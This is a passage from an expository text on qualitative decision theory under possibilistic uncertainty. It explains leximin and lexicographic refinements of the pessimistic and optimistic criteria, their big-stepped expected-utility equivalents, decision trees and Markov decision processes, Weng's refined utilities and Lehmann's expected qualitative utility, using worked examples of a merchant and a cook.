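Backward induction always finds an optimal plan under the possibilistic criteria because they satisfy weak monotonicity, which means that replacing part of a plan with something at least as good never makes the whole plan worse. Strict monotonicity would also require a better part to make the whole plan better. The merchant's choice of ship shows that the pessimistic criterion violates this requirement.

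### Comparing the next-worst consequence

A natural way for the merchant to break ties is to compare the worst consequences of two acts, then the next worst if those are equal, and so on. The generous and stingy buyers tie at 1, but their next-worst grades are 5 and 2, so the generous buyer ranks higher. The four plans now rank in the order of the table, with a tie only between the last two, which have identical consequences.

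This rule, called leximin, refines the pessimistic criterion for equally plausible states by keeping all the criterion's strict preferences and breaking some of its ties. The optimistic version, leximax, starts with the best consequences and works down.

Breaking ties takes one more step when states differ in plausibility. For each state, the pessimistic criterion takes two grades, the value of the consequence and the reversed possibility of the state, and uses only the higher. The refined rule uses both, comparing two states by their higher grades and breaking ties by their lower ones. It then compares two acts from their worst states upwards.

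Savage's cook faced four ties under the pessimistic criterion. Suppose a fresh egg has possibility 6 and a rotten one has possibility 3, which reverses to 4 on the six-step scale. The worst state for both the bowl and the cup is the rotten egg. The bowl's grades there are 4 and 1, since there would be nothing to eat, and the cup's are 4 and 3. The higher grades tie, so the lower ones decide in favour of the cup. The same method settles the other ties:

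| Possibility of fresh | Possibility of rotten | Acts that tied | Refined choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | bowl, cup | bowl |
| 6 | 3 | bowl, cup | cup |
| 6 | 4 | bowl, cup | cup |
| 4 | 6 | cup, throw away | throw away |

Breaking ties with the optimistic score favoured the bowl in the first three rows and left the fourth tied. The refined rule is more cautious and gives the cook a single best act for every opinion about the egg.

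### Writing the repair as an expected utility

Suitable numbers turn leximin into an expected utility. Give each consequence of grade k a disutility of 10⁵⁻ᵏ, so that grade 5 costs 1, grade 4 costs 10 and grade 1 costs 10,000. Adding up the costs over the three weather states gives:

| Act | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Fast ship, generous buyer | 10,000 + 1 + 1 = 10,002 |
| Slow ship, generous buyer | 10,000 + 10 + 10 = 10,020 |
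| Either ship, stingy buyer | 10,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 12,000 |

Dividing these totals by 3 gives the expected costs under equal probabilities, so the option with the lowest total has the highest expected utility. Leximin gives the same order.

The method works because one consequence of a lower grade carries a larger loss than several consequences of the next grade up combined. With a base of 10, it works for up to ten equally plausible states. With eleven states, an act with one consequence of grade 1 and ten of grade 5 has a total loss of 10,010, while an act with eleven consequences of grade 2 has a total loss of 11,000. The first act is therefore better by expected utility, but the second is better by leximin. A base of 11 makes the two rankings agree again.

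When states differ in plausibility, the steps must grow faster. The pessimistic criterion penalizes an act for a state that is both plausible and bad, and it measures the penalty by the smaller of the two grades, plausibility and badness. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a disutility. To make the product behave like the smaller grade, we can give the six grades these weights:

| Grade of possibility or badness | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
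|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

If the smaller of a state's two grades is k, the product of their weights is at least the square of k's weight. If it is below k, the product is at most the weight of the grade just below k. The square must therefore exceed that lower weight times the number of states, which holds here for up to nine states.

Suppose a rotten egg has possibility 4. The bowl then has a weighted badness of 10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻³, because having nothing to eat has badness 6. The cup has a weighted badness of about 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, because a five-egg omelette with a cup to wash has badness 4. The cup is better, as in the table of refined choices. Dividing the weights of the two states by their sum turns them into probabilities, about 0.999 for a fresh egg and 0.001 for a rotten one, without changing the order of the acts.

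### The theorem and its limits

Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, asked whether ordinal criteria could satisfy strict dominance, which both the possibilistic criteria and order-of-magnitude versions of expected utility violate. They found that ordinal criteria can satisfy it, and that requiring this leads to special kinds of expected utility. *Qualitative decision under uncertainty* (2005) is the journal version.

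Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, restate the result for single-step decisions. The lexicographic refinements of the pessimistic and optimistic criteria satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and each is exactly reproduced by some expected utility with big-stepped probabilities and utilities. Big-stepped probabilities have already provided closed beliefs about events, but for acts the utilities need big steps too.

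Fargier and Sabbadin still call these expected utilities qualitative, because procedures that use only minimum, maximum and the reversal of a scale give the same rankings. The numbers can vary a great deal without changing any choice, and in the merchant's case bases of 10, 50 and 1,000 all give the same order. The person only has to grade plausibility and value on a shared scale. Anyone who rejects that comparison between plausibility and value has the same reason to reject the refinement.

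The result does not extend to every Sugeno integral, the general formula behind both criteria. Daniel Ellsberg described a counterexample in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

A Sugeno integral can represent both preferences, for example with confidence grades of 3 for red, 2 for black, 3 for "red or yellow" and 4 for "black or yellow". No expected utility can, because if red is more probable than black, adding the probability of yellow to both cannot reverse the order. According to *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations*, the general refinement is instead a big-stepped Choquet integral. A Choquet integral is a kind of average in which a person's confidence that one of two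 mutually exclusive events will occur can differ from the sum of their confidences in each event.

The theorem means that, for each of the pessimistic and optimistic criteria, an expected utility maximizer with a single set of probabilities and utilities can share all of the criterion's strict preferences. The ordinal and expected utility approaches therefore need not conflict as theories of choice, although they often do for a person whose probabilities and utilities have smaller steps.

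Suppose the merchant can also sell the cargo at home for a consequence of grade 2. The refined pessimist sells at home, because that has a penalty of 3,000 and shipping to the generous buyer has a penalty of 10,002. If the merchant's utilities are the grades and the three kinds of weather are equally probable, selling at home has expected utility 2 and shipping has 11/3, so shipping is better by that measure. No rule for breaking ties can remove this disagreement, because the pessimistic criterion already ranks selling at home strictly above shipping.

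The refined rule gains strict dominance, but its choices again depend on how the states are listed, even when the evidence is the same. Plain possibility grades represent the cook's ignorance in the same way however finely the cook divides the states. The refined rule counts states, and its numerical form gives equally possible states equal probabilities. An ignorant cook who lists two states, fresh and rotten, is indifferent between a prize if the egg is fresh and the same prize if it is rotten. If the cook divides rotten into four kinds, a cook using the refined pessimistic rule prefers the bet on rotten, because it loses in one state while the bet on fresh loses in four.

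### Why a plan's whole path matters

Plans with several steps pose a further difficulty for the refinement. The usual method first reduces a plan to a list of final consequences. It gives each path the possibility of its most surprising step, and each consequence the possibility of its least surprising path. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016) show in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees* that this reduction can bring back the drowning effect before the lexicographic comparison begins.

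Their example uses a scale from 0 to 1. Two plans begin with the same action, which leads to a second decision with possibility 0.4 and otherwise, with possibility 1, to a consequence worth 0.8. The plans differ only at the second decision:

| | Possibility of a consequence worth 0.9 | Possibility of a consequence worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | 1 | 1 |
| Second plan | 0.5 | 1 |

An optimist who reaches the second decision should prefer the first plan, because it makes the good consequence more plausible. But reaching that decision has possibility only 0.4. Reduction takes the smaller possibility, so the good consequence has possibility 0.4 under both plans. The two reduced lists are identical, so no rule applied to them can distinguish the plans.

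Ben Amor and colleagues therefore compare complete paths. The path to the good consequence has grades 0.4, 1 and 0.9 under the first plan, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 under the second. The method compares the lowest grades first, which tie at 0.4, and then the next lowest, which are 0.9 and 0.5, so the first plan ranks higher. This comparison satisfies strict monotonicity, and an improvement at any decision that two plans share improves the whole plan.

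The algorithm is a form of backward induction that keeps a table for each plan instead of a single score. For the optimist, it works as follows:

1. At a final consequence, the table contains only its utility.
2. At a chance event, the algorithm adds the possibility of each branch to every row of the table for what follows, then stacks the tables. Each row now describes one path.
3. It sorts the grades within each row from lowest to highest, then sorts the rows from best to worst.
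4. At a decision, it compares the options' tables entry by entry and keeps the better one. The first difference decides.

The top left entry of the table is always the ordinary optimistic score, so the method never overturns a strict preference of the plain criterion. The pessimistic version reverses the possibilities and both sorting orders.

### Long plans and very small numbers

The link with expected utility also holds in decision trees, but the weights of different grades must be much further apart. A path through h chance events has h + 1 grades, counting its final utility, and there are bʰ paths if each event has b branches. Ben Amor and colleagues require the weight of each grade, raised to the power h + 1, to be more than bʰ times the weight of any lower grade. The condition must still hold after the weights at each chance event are divided by their sum.

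With two steps and two branches, weights of 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁸, 10⁻²⁶, 10⁻⁸⁰ and 10⁻²⁴² satisfy this for six grades. On the same pattern, a seventh grade would have weight 10⁻⁷²⁸, which a computer using standard double-precision arithmetic would round to zero, because the smallest positive number in that format is about 10⁻³²⁴. An ordinary program for maximizing expected utility therefore cannot always use the equivalence, even though it is mathematically exact.

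Ben Amor and colleagues timed the algorithms on random decision trees with ten grades of utility and two branches at each chance event. They generated 100 trees for each length from two to seven decisions. The lexicographic algorithm solved the largest trees, which had 5,461 decision nodes, in under 3.2 seconds on a laptop-class processor. The numerical version was 1.5 to 2 times faster, and the algorithms for the plain possibilistic criteria were faster still.

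The plan that was best by a plain criterion was also lexicographically best in at most 82% of cases, and the share fell as plans grew longer. The numerical version matched the lexicographic optimum in less than 80% of cases, because of rounding. Ties are therefore frequent enough to matter, especially in longer plans. But these percentages count any departure from the lexicographic optimum as a failure, even one in a remote branch, so they don't measure how much worse the other plans were. Random trees may also have more or fewer ties than real decisions.

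### Plans that return to the same situation

A tree repeats the same situation every time a different path leads to it. A Markov decision process avoids this by describing each situation once, along with the available actions and where each might lead. What happens next depends only on the current situation and action.

Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a company that is rich but unknown, which is worth 0.5. If it saves its money, it will most plausibly stay as it is, but with possibility 0.2 it will become poor, which is worth 0.3. If it advertises, it will become rich and famous, which is worth 0.7. Once famous, it saves, and may stay famous or become unknown again.

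In this model, a path is worth as much as its worst situation, and every path starts at 0.5. Over two periods, always saving and advertising first both score 0.5 under both criteria, although only saving can make the company poor. The starting value therefore hides the difference between the plans, just as the storm did for the merchant. If we compare whole paths, advertising wins, because the optimist's best path after advertising has 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 as its lowest grades, while the best path after saving has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

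The number of paths can double with each step, so keeping every path removes much of the benefit of the compact description. The 2019 paper also tests a shortcut that keeps only the most important rows of each table: the best paths for an optimist and the worst for a pessimist. The shortened table still has the plain score in its corner cell, so the plan it selects is always optimal by the plain criterion too.

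The test used 100 random processes for each length from two to seven steps, with 20 situations at each stage and four actions in each situation. The plain optimistic optimum was lexicographically best in at most 60% of cases. With 100 rows, the shortcut found a lexicographic optimum in about 80% of cases overall and at least 70% at every length. Its running time appeared to grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the time for the full tables grew exponentially.

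These tables make the refined rules harder to explain than the plain ones. Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *New directions in ordinal evaluation*, count ease of explanation among the main advantages of ordinal methods, along with robustness and needing less data. Most people can check a reason like "this plan avoids the worst plausible disaster", but a preference that depends on the fortieth row of a table is much harder to check, and a small change in one grade could reverse it.

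### Weng's lists of grades

Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, starts from Giang and Shenoy's pairs, which grade the possibility of the best and the worst consequence separately. Pairs distinguish more prospects than a single score but still leave many ties. With five consequences and eleven grades of possibility, Weng's formulas give 61,051 different prospects but only 21 values for them. Each of the two extreme values belongs to a single prospect, while with the utilities in Weng's example, 19,051 prospects share the middle value.

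One resulting tie is between a guaranteed second-best prize and a lottery that yields either the best or the second-best prize, where both outcomes are fully possible. Breaking ties in the pessimistic score with the optimistic score would not help much in general, since two scores on an eleven-step scale can form at most 121 combinations.

Weng also objects to reducing plans to their final consequences. Suppose a lottery most plausibly yields the best prize, but with possibility 0.1 leads to a second lottery. The second lottery also most plausibly yields the best prize, but yields the worst with possibility 0.5. Reduction gives the worst prize possibility 0.1, the same as if the first lottery led directly to it with that possibility. In the refined utility, Weng instead records both steps as the list (0.1, 0.5), which counts as less plausible than 0.1 alone.

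The refined theory allows three attitudes. Suppose a person can choose between a certain middling prize and a lottery over a fairly good and a fairly bad prize, both fully possible. Under the original pairs, the two options tie. Under the refined theory, a person who looks first at the prospects of the best consequence takes the lottery, while one who looks first at those of the worst takes the certain prize. For someone who gives both equal importance, the options are incomparable.

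Weng's theory treats repetition inconsistently. The definition deletes duplicate entries from the lists, but the worked example that separates the guaranteed second-best prize from the lottery keeps them. Without the duplicates, these two options tie again. Ben Amor and colleagues make the same general objection to refinements that merge similar paths. Such refinements cannot reflect how often something happens, so the drowning effect returns and no expected utility can reproduce the ranking. Weng suspected that a numerical expected utility could compute the refined values, but left this open, along with the exact relation to Fargier and Sabbadin's criteria.

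### Keeping the ties on purpose

All these refinements rest on the assumption that the ties are a defect. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, argues that they can be reasonable. Suppose two lottery tickets offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii, but losers get nothing with the first and a free magazine with the second. The second ticket is better by strict dominance. Lehmann thinks a person focused on the main prize could rationally be indifferent between them.

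A third ticket offers the same chance of a trip to Paris. After long thought, the person finds Hawaii and Paris equally good. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the Hawaii ticket with the magazine is then better than the Paris ticket. Lehmann finds it unreasonable for so slight an improvement to override such a careful judgment. This objection is persuasive for the comparison with Paris, where the judgment of equality was probably only approximate, but less so for the two Hawaii tickets, which differ only in the magazine.

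Lehmann's theory keeps ordinary probabilities but allows infinitely large and infinitely small utilities. In this theory, a positive number x is qualitatively larger than a positive number y only if (x − y)/x is at least some ordinary positive fraction. If ε is infinitesimal, 1 + ε is not qualitatively larger than 1, but 2ε is qualitatively larger than ε because it is twice as large.

If all utilities are ordinary numbers, this comparison is the usual one and the theory is expected utility theory, at least when utilities are bounded. With other utilities, it yields a version of Wald's worst-case rule. In the merchant's decision, let grade 1 be a loss of 1, grade 2 a loss of ε, grade 3 a loss of ε² and so on, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. If the weather outcomes are equally probable, the generous buyer has an expected loss of (1 + 2ε⁴)/3 and the stingy buyer has (1 + 2ε)/3. The difference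 is infinitesimal compared with either loss, so the acts tie, as they do for the plain pessimist.

Under the usual ordering of numbers, the generous buyer's cost is slightly lower, which matches the leximin ranking. Replacing ε with 0.1 and multiplying the total costs by 10,000 gives 10,002 and 12,000 again. The refinement and Lehmann's version of Wald's rule can therefore use the same expected costs and differ only in whether small differences between them count.

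Unlike Wald's rule, Lehmann's version also uses the probability of the worst consequence. If one route has a 0.3 probability of a storm and another has 0.2, their expected losses are about 0.3 and 0.2, so the second route is better under Lehmann's version, while Wald's rule would tie them.

The theory weakens two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity also fails in Pascal's wager. Lehmann's example is a patient who will die within weeks without an operation, and who prefers the operation however small its chance of giving them a long life. Independence is the principle that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect in the same proportions preserves a preference between them. In the theory, it holds unless the third prospect overrides the other two. One prize overrides another if, in any lottery between them, replacing the lesser prize with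 something worse makes no difference. For the person focused on the holiday, Hawaii overrides the magazine.

Lexicographic probabilities also give up continuity but keep independence. They make side issues count whenever the main issue is tied, while Lehmann wants side issues not to count at all. Lehmann proves that any lexicographic ordering that satisfies the new axioms also satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so the two generalizations overlap only in ordinary expected utility.

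Giving up independence makes the zero point of utility matter. In the boat example, adding 50 to every utility changed nothing. Here, 2ε is better than ε, but adding 1 to both makes them tie. Lehmann notes that psychologists have observed a similar asymmetry between gains and losses, but does not claim that the theory explains it.

Lehmann proves a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and a second theorem that derives a unique set of ordinary probabilities from preferences among acts. Both assume that all utilities are positive or zero. The theory's version of Wald's rule uses negative utilities, and Lehmann leaves the axioms for that case to later work. The cook also needs more information to use this theory than to use possibility theory, because someone who can say only that a rotten egg would be fairly surprising has no probabilities to put into it.
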